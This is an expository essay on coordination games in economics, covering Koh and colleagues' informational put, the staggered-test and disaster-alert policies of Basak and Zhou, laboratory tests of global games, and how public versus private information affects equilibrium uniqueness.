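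Suppose that when nobody is attacking, a strong regime fails at a rate of 2 percent a year and a weak one at 20 percent, and that people initially think the regime is strong with probability 0.3. If it survives a year without an attack, that probability rises to 0.34 even if the designer announces nothing. The designer can no longer keep the belief constant, so the original proof does not apply directly.

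It needs only modest changes, because this kind of news helps her. As long as the regime stands, the belief rises. If people are refraining from attack, participation rises too and the lower boundary falls, so the contagion argument still holds for everyone it already covered. Bad news arrives only when the regime fails, which is too late to save it. Koh and colleagues sketch the changes to the proof and conclude that the put still removes the gap. An early, precise test is still the best way out of the lower dominance region.

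Outside news about a venture can also be bad while people still have something to lose. Suppose a report will arrive at a random time, on average after one gap between ticks, and will move the belief up or down by 0.06 with equal probability. Without the report, joining can make sense at any belief above 0.25 when everyone is in. With it, a person who joins at 0.26 risks the belief dropping to 0.20, where everyone leaves, before she can get out. This risk lowers her expected payoff by 0.056 a year, more than the 0.02 a year she gains if everyone stays, so she stays out even if she trusts everyone else to join whenever joining is reasonable. In the best case, people now join only above about 0.278, and no promise from the designer can change that.

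At most, the designer can get people to join wherever they do in this best case. In October 2025, Koh (2025) gave *Informational Puts* a new abstract, which claims that the designer can achieve this by adding the put to a general outside learning process, leaving only the largest equilibrium that rational players could reach. Koh contrasts this with the risk-dominant selection in Frankel and Pauzner's model. The December 2024 full text covers only the regime-change case, so it does not give the general theorem's conditions on the learning process.

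One condition, stated in the abstract, is that the outside learning is "exogenous", as it is when news arrives whatever people do. A rival who publishes something damaging whenever participation dips would violate this condition.

### Joining for good

Some choices are hard to undo, such as building a factory. Koh and colleagues consider a version of the venture that starts with no participants, in which people can join when their clocks tick but can never leave. This makes waiting more attractive, because a person who holds off can still choose either option at her next tick.

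The same policy, with smaller sizes, still leaves one equilibrium. After a good test result, everyone joins and nobody regrets it. After a bad one, a person may be stuck in a failing venture for ever, not just until her next tick. The proof adds that loss to the risk she bears, so the tolerance has to be smaller. If clocks tick once a year, then at a distance of 0.05 from the lower boundary the designer would act when about 73 people in a million were missing, instead of 182.

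Irreversibility can help a small group coordinate even without a designer. Gale (1995), in *Dynamic Coordination Games*, studied players who each decide when to make an investment that pays more as others invest, and found that finite groups behave differently from infinite ones. Suppose two investors face the venture at a belief of 0.3, can act once a month, and discount at 5 percent a year. If one invests, the other knows she cannot withdraw and invests a month later. The first investor loses 0.075 during that month and then earns 0.1 a year forever, which is worth about 2. It is therefore not an equilibrium for neither of them ever to invest, although in an infinite population it is an equilibrium for nobody to invest, because one person's investment doesn't affect anyone else's decision.

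The advantage fades as the group grows. If each investor drew in only one more the following month, a group of a thousand would take 83 years to assemble, and the first investor would lose about 13 in present value. The put works in large groups, where this chain fails, because it does not rely on any individual's influence.

The option to wait can also reduce coordination. *Delay and Learning in Coordination* (Chamley and Zhou, 2022) studies privately informed investors who can delay and see whether the number of early investors passed a threshold. When the discount rate or the time between periods is small, there is less coordination than if everyone had to choose at once. Investors then lose little by waiting, so many wait, which leaves less early investment to learn from.

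### Attacking for good

When the designer wants to prevent the irreversible choice, waiting helps her. Two papers by Basak and Zhou design policies based on this, none of which require random clocks.

*Diffusing Coordination Risk* (Basak and Zhou, 2020) studies people who decide one after another whether to attack a regime. They have private information about its strength and can't see what earlier people did. The designer repeatedly publishes viability tests, which reveal whether the regime has survived the attacks so far. If the tests are frequent enough, there is a unique equilibrium in cutoff strategies, in which nobody attacks a regime that has passed the latest test, whatever their private information.

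To see why, suppose a regime of strength s falls when the share of people who attack exceeds s. Attacking yields 0.8 if the regime falls and −0.2 if it survives, and not attacking yields 0. Each person's signal of s has an error of at most 0.1. If everyone moves at once, the global-games argument applies and every regime with s below 0.8 falls.

Suppose the population is split into K equal groups that move in turn, with a test before each. A pass shows that the regime has survived the attacks of all earlier groups. When the last group moves, only its own members can still attack, and they can bring down only a regime within 1/K of falling. For any cutoff the group might use, the person at the cutoff gives a probability of at most 1/(1 + K/5) to the regime being that weak. With more than 20 groups, this probability is below 20 percent, so nobody in the last group attacks after a pass. The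 group before it knows this and faces the same calculation, and so on back to the first. Every regime stronger than 0 therefore survives.

Basak and Zhou apply the result to a borrower who fears that lenders will refuse to renew their loans. Spreading the due dates widely enough prevents panic. Like the clocks in the put, the staggered dates keep lenders from all acting at once. The policy fails if the groups of lenders sharing a due date are too large. It also fails if lenders can choose their own dates, because they may all choose the same one.

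In *Panics and Early Warnings*, Basak and Zhou (2025) let people attack at any time. Their policy is a "timely disaster alert", an announcement at a set early date. Basak and Zhou (2019), in *Timely Persuasion*, describe the alert as disclosing whether the regime will fall regardless of what people do from then on. They assume that an attack is irreversible, that delaying it lowers the payoff by an amount that approaches zero as the delay does, and that people always have some doubt about whether attacking is right.

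The alert works by making people's intentions predictable. Suppose the payoffs are the same, but the alert comes after a week and delaying an attack by a week reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.01.

| What a person does | Payoff if the regime falls | Payoff if it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks at once | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Waits, then attacks even without an alert | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| Waits, and attacks only after an alert | 0.79 | 0 |

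Someone who means to attack whether or not the alert comes should attack at once, because waiting loses 0.01. Anyone who has waited is therefore planning to follow the alert. If there is no alert, nobody who waited attacks, and the regime survives. Waiting therefore guarantees the right choice, with a loss of only 0.01. It is better than attacking at once for anyone who sees at least a 5 percent chance that the regime would survive even if everyone attacked. If everyone has that much doubt, they all wait, and only regimes that were doomed anyway fall. Basak and Zhou prove that waiting for the alert and following it is the only strategy left for rational players.

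Each assumption about delay matters. If waiting carried no penalty, people might wait and then attack without an alert, and a panic could start after the announcement. If even a short delay carried a large penalty, as it does for depositors whom a bank pays in order of arrival, people would not wait. If being second in line reduced a person's payoff by 0.2, they would wait only if they thought survival at least as likely as failure.

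The alert also suits only a designer whose sole concern is whether the regime survives, because everyone attacks immediately if it sounds. Koh and colleagues quote Basak and Zhou's warning that the policy is not desirable for someone who wants to keep the attack small or delay it even when the regime is certain to fail. Basak and Zhou suggested that private messages might help such a designer, but Koh and colleagues show that public tests are enough if people can move only at scattered moments and the starting belief is above the lower boundary.

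| | Informational put | Frequent viability tests | Timely disaster alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people can act | when their clocks tick | in a fixed order | whenever they like |
| Private information | none | yes | yes |
| What the designer publishes if all goes well | nothing | every test result | whether the alert sounds |
| What she wants | as much participation as possible | the regime's survival | the regime's survival |
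| Where it fails | everyone can leave at once | too many people move between tests | delay is free, or any delay is costly |

When people can all attack at the same instant and already know the payoffs, information cannot help, and the known remedy uses money. Koh describes *Delaying the Deviation*, a 2025 paper with Anna Merotto, in which the designer offers people incentives, randomised across people and over time, to postpone an attack. Nobody attacks, even if attacking is risk-dominant and would leave everyone better off. The designer pays nothing if all goes well and almost nothing if it does not. People need only be rational and sure that the others are rational too, whereas the put, at its published sizes, relies on hundreds of rounds of such reasoning.

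## Whether people reason as the theory requires

At a belief of 0.3, the proof that everyone stays in the venture takes about 600 rounds of reasoning with the published test sizes, or 18 if the designer tolerates a larger shortfall. A person who follows the argument must be rational, think that the others are rational, think that the others think so too, and so on, with one layer for each round. She must also keep believing this after some people have left, although nobody leaves in the only equilibrium.

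### Trusting the others after some have left

The unlimited version of this assumption is common knowledge of rationality. In *Backward Induction and Common Knowledge of Rationality* (1995), Robert Aumann proved that it leads players to the outcome predicted by reasoning backwards from the end of the game, provided the game is finite and players move one at a time and see every earlier move. His definition of rationality is demanding, because at every point where a player might have to move, including points that her own plan would never lead to, she must not know of a plan that would serve her better.

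The venture has infinitely many players and no last move, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, but the put needs a similar assumption. Suppose the belief is 0.3 and 182 people in a million have just left, when according to the theory none of them should have. A person whose clock ticks now can treat the departures as mistakes and keep trusting the others, or she can conclude that people don't reason the way the theory assumes. At this belief, staying is worthwhile only if participation remains above 0.9, so if she expects more than a tenth of the population to leave for good, whatever the tests show, she has reason to leave too.

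Under some theories of play, people infer what others intend or expect from their earlier moves instead of explaining those moves away. Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger (2023), in *Coordination via delay*, study players who can wait before choosing between a safe action and one with a higher payoff if everyone takes it. Waiting means passing up the safe action, which suggests that the player intends to take the other action later. If players also help others whenever doing so doesn't lower their own payoff, the only remaining outcome is that everyone waits and then takes the action with the higher payoff. In the venture, this reasoning could work against the designer, because someone who leaves when she could have stayed may be revealing that she expects others to leave.

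Koh and colleagues answer "Yes and no" to whether their result requires more of people than earlier ones did. One-shot games with private signals also rely on long chains of reasoning about others. The private scores that guaranteed 0.58 in the one-shot venture needed more than 3,000 rounds of reasoning, five times as many as the put. But in a one-shot game nobody sees anyone deviate before choosing. Koh and colleagues accept that their stronger result rests on arguably stronger assumptions, since common knowledge of rationality has to survive events that should never have happened.

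Koh and colleagues describe work in which Chen, Holden, Kunimoto, Sun and Wilkening (2023) try to do without that assumption by requiring common knowledge of rationality only at the start of the game and letting people believe anything after a surprise. Their designer can choose the order of moves, which the venture's designer cannot. The put's proof would fail under such a weak assumption, because people could react to a good test result by expecting everyone to leave.

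### Fewer rounds with riskier tests

Few people reason through hundreds of rounds. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, conclude from several earlier experiments that people don't get beyond three levels of beliefs about beliefs. With the published test sizes, three rounds of reasoning lower the belief above which people join only from 0.417, where they would join whatever others did, to 0.415.

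However, the number of rounds of reasoning depends on the tests. By the earlier bound on a person's gain, joining is worthwhile if the probability of a bad result is below 6D, where D is the distance from the belief down to the lower boundary. At a belief of 0.3, D is 0.05, so the limit is 30 percent, compared with a probability of half a percent in the published policy. Riskier tests raise the belief further when they succeed, so fewer rounds are needed.

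The table shows the belief above which people join after each round, assuming everyone joins at the start. In the riskiest tests, the designer reacts to a tiny shortfall, raises the belief by 95 percent of the largest step that still makes joining worthwhile, and lowers it halfway to the boundary after a bad result, as before.

| Rounds of reasoning | Published sizes | Tolerance of 3D² | Riskiest tests |
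|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.416 | 0.395 | 0.349 |
| 2 | 0.416 | 0.379 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 0.415 | 0.366 | 0.308 |
| 4 | 0.414 | 0.355 | 0.298 |

With the riskiest tests, four rounds of reasoning are enough at a belief of 0.3, and people who manage only three would still join at 0.31. But a test at 0.3 now gives a bad result 29 percent of the time, which lowers the belief to 0.275, where people need eleven rounds to be sure that the others will stay. If they can't reason that far, they may all leave. A designer who foresees this would rather not run the test, since her promise was credible only because people would stay after a bad result.

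Players need the least reasoning when a test can give conclusive bad news. Suppose the designer promises a test that either raises the belief that the venture is good from 0.3 to just above 0.417, with probability 0.72, or proves that the venture is bad. After a good result, joining is best whatever the others do. A person whose belief is 0.3 then only has to be sure that the others are rational, and she gains at least 0.007 a year by joining. But running this test would cut the designer's discounted average participation from 1 to 0.86, so the designer would be strongly tempted to skip it, more so than with tests that require more reasoning from players.

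### Speculative attacks in the laboratory

People may also coordinate through experience or rules of thumb, without a long chain of reasoning. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) tested this in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, an experiment modelled on currency attacks. Their 2002 working paper gives the design and the numbers used here.

The experiment consisted of 25 sessions with 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, 15 to a session. Each student chose repeatedly between a safe option, which paid 20 or 50 points, and an attack, which paid Y points if enough of the 15 joined it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90, and a higher Y also meant that fewer attackers were needed. At Y = 50, success took eight attackers in the harder version and five in the easier one. In 13 sessions everybody saw Y. In the other 12, each student saw only a private number within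 10 of it. After every round of ten choices, the students learned how many had attacked and what they had earned.

When everyone knows Y, the theory allows many outcomes. In the harder version, with a safe payment of 20, "all attack" and "nobody attacks" are both equilibria for any Y between 20 and 76. In practice, almost every group settled on a threshold and attacked when Y was above it.

| Safe payment and difficulty | Lowest threshold in any equilibrium | Global-games prediction | Observed, public information | Observed, private information | Highest threshold in any equilibrium |
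|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, easier | 20 | 32.4 | 26.6 | 29.4 | 73.3 |
| 20, harder | 20 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 44.2 | 76 |
| 50, easier | 50 | 61.0 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 73.3 |
| 50, harder | 50 | 66.0 | 52.8 | 54.7 | 76 |

The global-games prediction, in which the marginal person is unsure how many others will act, matches the direction of every change. Thresholds rose when the safe payment rose and when the attack became harder. But the students usually attacked more readily than predicted, especially when the safe payment was 50. The two rows with the easier attack come from only two sessions for each kind of information.

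Some of these choices required a lot of confidence in the other players. In the harder version, where the safe payment was 50, groups with public information attacked when Y was about 53 or higher. A student at that threshold gave up a certain 50 points for a chance at 53, which makes sense only if she is about 95 percent sure that at least six of the other 14 will attack too.

Heinemann and colleagues concluded that outcomes were about equally predictable with public and private information, although in theory public information creates several equilibria. Thresholds were 2.45 points lower with public information, which makes a successful attack about 3 percentage points more likely. A single value of Y separated all the failed attacks from all the successful ones in 24 of the 26 stages with public information and in 9 of the 24 with private information.

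These results weaken the case for preparing for the worst equilibrium. In every version of the game, observed thresholds were far below the highest one, at which people attack only if they can succeed alone. A designer who wanted these students to attack would have been too cautious in assuming that they would use that threshold.

The venture at a belief of 0.3 is a harder case, because it needs 90 percent of the population to stay, while the students at a threshold of 53 needed fewer than half of their group. Heinemann and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battaglio and Beil, in which pairs of players reached the best equilibrium even in unfavourable conditions, but groups of 14 to 16 did so only after they had coordinated well in other versions of the game. Earlier play mattered in the currency-attack experiment too. When groups moved to a safe payment of 20 after starting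 at 50, where fewer attackers are needed at the threshold, their thresholds were about 5 points lower than in groups that started at 20.

The students' mistakes also matter. In the first round, an average of fewer than 11 of the 15 students made choices that fitted any sensible threshold. The average rose to nearly 13 after one round of feedback, and in the last four rounds the number was at least 13 in every session. But 13 of 15 is only 87 percent, less than the share the venture needs at 0.3, although people who choose erratically would not all leave. More importantly, the students improved because they saw the results of their choices. Under the put, nobody sees how others react to a test, because in equilibrium the designer never runs one.

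A few stubborn people would also set off the put by themselves. Suppose one person in a hundred never joins and everyone else always does. The target keeps rising towards full participation, so with the published sizes and clocks that tick once a year, a test is due about every six days. Each test has roughly a half-percent chance of a bad result, so the chance of at least one bad result in a year is about one in four. The designer could lower the target, but she would have to know how many people will never join.

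### Experiments with other information

Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) ran an experiment on the two-player global games of Carlsson and van Damme. As Heinemann and colleagues describe an early version, players behaved alike whether their information was public or private, converging on the equilibrium that the theory selects for private information. But in that equilibrium each player also takes the action with the highest guaranteed payoff, so the result is as consistent with caution as with the theory.

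In *Costly information acquisition in a speculative attack*, Szkup and Trevino (2015) let participants pay for more precise private signals. Participants broadly followed the strategies that the theory suggests, but they responded differently to greater precision. The theory predicts that play approaches the risk-dominant equilibrium as signals become more precise. Participants instead moved towards the efficient equilibrium, which is best for the players.

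In the venture, a drift towards efficiency would help the designer only if the players also gain from full participation. If staying out pays 1 − A, everyone is better off when nobody joins, so the drift would lead people away from the outcome she wants. In theory the put still selects the largest equilibrium, but in practice she would be working against a tendency that the laboratory results suggest is real.

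None of these experiments includes a designer who watches participation and responds to it, so they test the assumptions behind the put but not the put itself. A laboratory test would need a different starting point from the worked example. In a group of 15 with everyone in and a belief of 0.3, the lower boundary is at 0.25. One departure raises it to 0.272, a second to 0.294, and a third to 0.317, which is above the belief, so leaving is then best even if everyone else comes back. The designer would have to act on the first or second departure, when she couldn't yet tell a mistake from a loss of confidence. Starting at a belief of 0.4 would leave room for six departures. Participants would also need to play often enough to see some tests run.

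### Draghi's promise and the 2009 stress tests

Economists often cite Draghi's "whatever it takes" speech of 26 July 2012 as evidence from outside the laboratory. Investors had been demanding high interest rates from Spain and Italy, partly because they feared that other investors would stop lending to those countries. In September the European Central Bank announced a programme under which it could buy unlimited amounts of short-dated bonds from countries that accepted certain conditions. Interest rates fell, and the bank bought no bonds under the programme over the following decade.

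The episode resembles the put in that a promise calmed people and the bank never had to carry it out. But Draghi told investors that the bank would spend money, and this changed what they could expect to earn if others stopped lending, which the put cannot do. His promise is closer to the guarantee that covers joiners' losses. Interest rates fell in response to both the speech and the expected purchases, so we can't tell from their fall whether a speech with no money behind it would have worked.

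The 2009 US stress tests came closer to providing real information about fundamentals. Regulators estimated how much each of the 19 largest bank groups would lose in a deep recession. In May they published the results for each bank, which showed that ten needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. Most of the ten raised what they needed without further government money, and confidence in the banks recovered.

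The Treasury had already promised to provide capital to any tested bank that couldn't raise enough itself. A poor result therefore meant that the bank would get more capital from someone, whereas a fail in the venture means that everyone leaves. All 19 groups had both the test and the promise, so comparing them with one another can't separate the two effects. Comparing them with untested banks doesn't help much either, because those were smaller and had no such promise. The regulators also published everything on a set date, whereas the designer of the put stays silent unless participation falls short.

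Neither episode therefore tests the put. Both fit the idea that people can move from a bad equilibrium to a good one when they become more confident about what others will do, but they fit equally well the simpler view that people lend when someone is ready to cover their losses.

### Paying people to wait

A designer who can pay people more can rely on fewer steps of reasoning about others. In the one-shot venture at a belief of 0.3, paying people according to a ranking cost 0.405 per head, but each person had to count on everyone ahead of her, who counted on everyone ahead of them. Suppose the designer instead pays half the population slightly more than 0.9 each, so that they join whatever others do, and the other half slightly more than 0.4. This costs about 0.65 per head, or 60 percent more, but people in the second half need to be sure only that those in the first half are rational.

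First-order certainty of rationality means being sure that others are rational, without having to be sure of what they think about others. In *Delaying the Deviation*, Koh and Merotto claim that their randomised payments for postponing an attack require only this and are not expensive. According to Koh's summary, the designer would also want to carry out the scheme after any deviation, and it works for people with different payoffs even though the payments aren't tailored to them. Koh suggests that the scheme may help explain why firms stagger contract expiry dates.

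The scheme, unlike the put, also does not need a dominant state from which a contagion could start. But the designer must be able to make payments, and the model assumes that an attack is irreversible.

If the proof holds, it answers the objection about hundreds of rounds, but only for a designer who has money to spend. In October 2025, Koh's CV listed the draft as available on request and soon to appear online. Laboratory participants might find first-order certainty easier than deep reasoning. But even first-order certainty may be too much to assume, because up to two in fifteen participants still make choices that fit no sensible rule after more than a hundred decisions.

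## Why public information restores multiplicity in global games but removes it here

In a global game, people settle on one equilibrium because their private signals differ, and a sufficiently informative public signal can bring the other equilibria back by helping people predict one another. In the venture played over time, nobody has private signals and all news is public, yet the designer's promise of more public news leaves only one equilibrium. The two results are compatible because the news arrives at different times. In the global game, people already have the public news when they choose. In the venture, more news may arrive after one person has chosen and before others do, and it can change what the others will choose.

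### A public forecast in a global game

In the version of the one-shot venture where quality y can lie anywhere on a scale, the gain from joining is A + y. Before anyone chooses, everybody sees the same forecast m, which differs from y by a normal error with standard deviation τ. Each person also sees a private signal x, whose independent normal error has standard deviation σ. Apart from a constant shift in payoffs, this is a model that Morris and Shin solve in their survey.

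A person's best estimate of y is a weighted average of the forecast and her signal, (σ²m + τ²x)/(σ² + τ²). Suppose everyone joins when their estimate is above a cutoff k. A person whose estimate is exactly k expects the others' signals to average k too, but the others will also take the forecast into account. If k is above the forecast, this pulls their estimates below k, so she expects fewer than half of them to join. The share she expects is Φ(√γ(m − k)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

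γ = (σ²/τ⁴) · (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²).

The number γ is large when the forecast is precise relative to the private signals. At an equilibrium cutoff she is indifferent, so

k + Φ(√γ(m − k)) = 0.

When k rises a little, the quality she expects rises by the same amount. The share she expects to join falls by at most √γ/√(2π) times that amount, because the normal density never exceeds 1/√(2π). If γ is at most 2π, the rise in quality always outweighs the fall in participation, so only one k solves the equation. If γ is larger, the fall in participation exceeds the rise in quality when k is near m, and for some forecasts three values of k solve the equation.

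Suppose the forecast has an error of 0.1 and is −0.5, halfway between the quality levels at which joining and staying out become dominant.

| Private error σ | γ | Equilibrium cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | 13.9 | −0.955, −0.5 and −0.045 |

In the second row, each private signal is twice as accurate as the forecast, and there are already several equilibria again. If the true quality is −0.5, nearly everyone's estimate lies between −0.6 and −0.4. Everyone then joins under the lowest equilibrium cutoff, and nobody joins under the highest. The number of equilibria changes from one to three as the private error rises past about 0.035, roughly a third of the public error.

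With a private error of 0.05, several equilibria exist only if the forecast is between −0.57 and −0.43. At a forecast of −0.9, which corresponds to the starting belief of 0.3, nearly everyone stays out in the only equilibrium. An equilibrium in which most people join exists at that forecast only if private errors exceed about 0.27, which makes people rely mostly on the forecast.

### When all signals become precise

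When both errors are small, the equilibrium is unique if approximately σ ≤ 3.5τ², where σ is the private error and τ is the public error. With a public error of 0.1, the private error can be at most 0.035, but with a public error of 0.01, it can be at most 0.00035. As information improves, private signals must become more accurate relative to public ones to keep the equilibrium unique.

*Public information, private information, and the multiplicity of equilibria in coordination games* (Hellwig 2002) shows that the equilibria of the game with common knowledge return if the variance of the public error shrinks at more than half the rate of the variance of the private errors, for example by more than a factor of 10 each time the private variance shrinks by a factor of 100. Hellwig (2000), a working paper with almost the same title, had argued more broadly that several equilibria survive as long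 as some valuable public information exists.

Even when the equilibrium is unique, the forecast affects people more than its information alone would justify. In the first row of the table, if the forecast drops from −0.5 to −0.6, a private signal 0.004 higher would restore a person's estimate of the quality. But the cutoff also rises, from −0.5 to −0.373, because each person expects the bad forecast to discourage the others, so her signal has to be 0.136 higher before she joins. Morris and Shin call the ratio between these two amounts, for small changes in the forecast, the publicity multiplier. Here it is about 35. They cite a finding by Michael Chwe that advertisers pay extra per viewer to reach very large audiences for products, such as beer, that people buy partly because others do.

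If σ equals τ² and both errors shrink towards zero, people end up ignoring the forecast when they estimate quality, but it can still affect the outcome. With a forecast of −2/3, the cutoff tends to −0.435 instead of −0.5, because each person thinks the others have seen slightly worse signals than she has. The survey gives a cutoff equivalent to −0.3 for this case, which does not follow from its own formula.

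### When prices supply the public signal

The usual global-games argument lets private errors shrink while the public error stays fixed. Angeletos and Werning (2004), in *Crises and Prices*, object that the public error may not be able to stay fixed, because much public information comes from prices, which reflect what people know privately. In their model, a regime falls if the share of people who attack it exceeds its strength. Before deciding whether to attack, people trade an asset whose payout equals the regime's strength. Random changes in the asset's supply keep the price from fully revealing that strength.

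Better-informed traders trade more strongly on what they know, so the price reveals more. As a signal of strength, the price has an error equal to the traders' risk aversion times the size of the supply noise times the square of the private error. The equilibrium is unique when the private error is at most about 2.5 times the square of the public error.

Suppose risk aversion times supply noise is 10. If the private error is 0.2, the price has an error of 0.4, and the largest private error compatible with a unique equilibrium is 0.401. The actual private error is half of that, so the equilibrium is unique. If the private error halves to 0.1, the error in the price falls to 0.1. The limit is now 0.025, and several equilibria return. Had the public error stayed at 0.4, halving the private error would have made uniqueness more secure. In this example there are several equilibria whenever the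 private error is below about 0.16. (The paper's formula for this threshold has the risk-aversion term on the wrong side of the inequality.)

If the asset's payout instead depends on the size of the attack, the price itself may have several possible values. A high price leads people to expect a small attack, which justifies the high price.

Whether the price restores multiplicity depends on how the market works. Angeletos and Werning also consider risk-neutral traders whose trading costs rise with the square of the amount traded. The lower risk that comes with better information doesn't lead them to trade more aggressively, so the error in the price stops falling once private signals are precise. If the asset's payoff depends on the regime's strength, the equilibrium is unique when the errors in private signals are small enough.

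### News that has not arrived yet

In the venture played over time, people have no private signals, which is the extreme case in which γ is infinite. A one-shot game with the same information has several equilibria at any belief between 1/4 and 3/4. The put relies on a different mechanism, which economists discovered in games where people choose at different times.

In Frankel and Pauzner's model, workers choose between manufacturing and cottage production and can switch only at random moments. Manufacturing pays more when more people work in it and less when oil is expensive. Suppose that above 1,000 dollars a barrel, cottage production is better whatever others do. If the price were fixed at 999 dollars, everyone might stay in manufacturing for ever. But if the price fluctuates, it could easily pass 1,000 before a worker's next chance to switch, and others would then leave manufacturing.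 She therefore chooses cottage production at 999 dollars. Since everyone can work this out, she also chooses it at 998, and so on. The same argument works upwards from very low prices, and the two arguments meet at one dividing line, which depends on how many people already work in each sector.

Without fluctuations this model has several equilibria, but arbitrarily small fluctuations leave only one if they meet three conditions. They must be able to reach the regions where one choice is dominant, even if this is very unlikely. Today's price must help predict tomorrow's, and changes must be frequent enough that a worker expects some before she can switch again.

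In the venture, Koh and colleagues treat the public belief as the counterpart of the oil price. It moves continuously and unpredictably when small pieces of news arrive, as likely up as down. The dividing line for the worked example is easy to calculate if the news is so fine-grained that the belief hardly moves while a person is stuck with her choice. On the line, a tiny piece of good news makes people start joining and a tiny piece of bad news makes them start leaving, and whichever movement gains a lead soon carries everyone along. If everyone is joining, participation rises at a rate proportional to 1 − A, and if everyone is leaving, it falls at a rate proportional to A. The climb therefore wins with probability 1 − A. A person on the line expects average participation of

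(1 − A)(1 − 2(1 − A)/3) + A(2A/3) = (1 + A)/3,

so she is indifferent at a belief of 7/12 − A/6. The table compares this with the lowest beliefs at which the put makes people join.

| Share inside | Small symmetric news | Put | Small symmetric news, very frequent ticks | Put, very frequent ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.5 | 0.500 |

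When people can revise very often, the dividing line under symmetric news is a belief of 1/2, whatever the current participation. Global games select the same cutoff in the one-shot venture. *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World* (Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner, 2001) proves a similar result for randomly paired players whose payoffs follow a random walk. As the frictions disappear, each player ignores what the others are doing and switches to the risk-dominant action at the first opportunity. If frictions remain, as in the first two columns, the outcome can also depend on past play.

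At a belief of 0.3 with everyone in, symmetric news therefore removes the equilibrium the designer wants, leaving only the one in which everyone exits. Under the same averaging rule and frictions, the put preserves only the equilibrium the designer wants. It can do so because the designer chooses both the shape and the timing of the news.

A symmetric piece of news that might lift the belief from 0.3 to 0.325 is equally likely to lower it to 0.275. After enough bad news the belief falls below 0.25, where people leave whatever others do, and the fear of this makes people leave even at higher beliefs where joining would have made sense. The put's lopsided test never takes the belief below that boundary, so only the region where joining is certain can spread. The test also comes only when participation falls short, whereas outside news comes regardless of participation, and a person who stays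 has to bear the risk that it will be bad.

The advantage of the put is largest when everyone has joined the venture and disappears when nobody has. Nobody can leave an empty venture, so even under symmetric news a first joiner on the dividing line can count on others to follow. She therefore joins whenever joining makes sense at all, and the put cannot improve on that.

### How fast people learn in private

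More accurate private signals help to select the risk-dominant action in a one-shot global game, but they can have the opposite effect if they keep improving. In *Inertial Coordination Games*, Koh, Li and Uzui (2024) study people who choose again in every period. The gain from joining depends on how many people joined in the previous period, just as a currency's weakness today depends on how much past attacks have drained the central bank's reserves. People learn privately about the fundamental over time and do not see past participation.

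The equilibrium is unique because people respond to past actions, which can no longer change. A person has to guess what others did last period, which depends on what they believed about the period before, and so on back to an initial share that everyone knows. In the long run, everyone joins if the fundamental is above some threshold and nobody does if it is below. By the main theorem, this is the risk-dominant threshold if the precision of people's beliefs grows more slowly than the square of time. If precision grows faster than that, the long-run outcome depends on the initial share for some fundamentals.

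Suppose the venture's gain is y plus last period's share, and each person starts with a private signal whose error is 0.1. In the slow case, everyone gets one more such signal each period, so precision grows in proportion to time. In the fast case, each person meets a random other person every period and they pool what they know, so precision doubles each period.

| Share who join at the start | Long-run cutoff, slow learning | Long-run cutoff, fast learning |
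|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | −0.5 | −0.64 |
| 10 percent | −0.5 | −0.36 |

A venture of quality −0.6 that starts with 90 percent of people keeps going if they learn fast and collapses if they learn slowly, because the cutoff moves each period by an amount proportional to their remaining uncertainty. A person who is still unsure of the quality is also unsure of what others did, and this doubt moves the cutoff towards −0.5. If the uncertainty disappears quickly, the cutoff stops before it gets there.

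Fast private learning therefore works much like a precise public signal, because people soon become nearly certain of the fundamental and of one another. Koh and colleagues use this to connect two explanations of bank failures. If depositors learn slowly, only the bank's health matters in the end, but if they learn fast, a large enough initial shock can bring down a sound bank. People in their model reason about what others have already done, whereas in the venture with random clocks a person has to guess what others will do, so news that arrives during the wait can change the outcome, as the put does.

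### Prediction, design and who gains

An analyst uses a global game to predict what people will do when nobody arranges their information, while the designer of a put arranges it to change what they do. Neither the risk-dominant action nor the largest equilibrium is chosen for the players' benefit, and Koh and colleagues' policy works whether or not the players would prefer the largest equilibrium.

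In the worked example, when the belief is 0.3 and everyone is in, everyone stays under the put but leaves under small symmetric news. The table gives the average yearly payoff per person, discounted at the players' own rate, for two ways of completing the payoffs. People behave the same way in both because the gain from joining is the same.

| Payoff from staying out | Put: everyone stays | Symmetric news: everyone leaves |
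|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
| 1 − A | 0.10 | 0.38 |

The put protects people from a costly collapse in the first row, but in the second it keeps them in a venture they would be much better off abandoning together.

Public information can also harm people when there is only one equilibrium. In Morris and Shin (2002), *Social Value of Public Information*, each person wants to choose a number close to an unknown fundamental and close to what others choose. The gains from matching others are zero-sum, so society benefits only when people's numbers are close to the fundamental. Each person sees a public signal and a private one. Because the public signal also helps predict what others will choose, people give it more weight than its accuracy justifies, and its error affects everyone's choice.

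If w is the weight that people put on matching others, the expected loss to society is

[α + β(1 − w)²] / [α + β(1 − w)]².

More precise public information increases this loss when its precision α is less than (2w − 1)(1 − w)β. For example, with w = 3/4 and β = 1, the loss is 1 without a public signal and rises to 1.33 at α = 1/8. It returns to 1 at α = 1/2 and falls to 0.68 at α = 1, where the two signals are equally precise.

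Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that this result supports transparency. The expression (2w − 1)(1 − w) is at most 1/8, so a small improvement in public information can do harm only if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as each person's private signal. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely because central banks spend far more on forecasting than any private agent. He also showed that a public signal as precise as the private ones always leaves society better off than no public signal.

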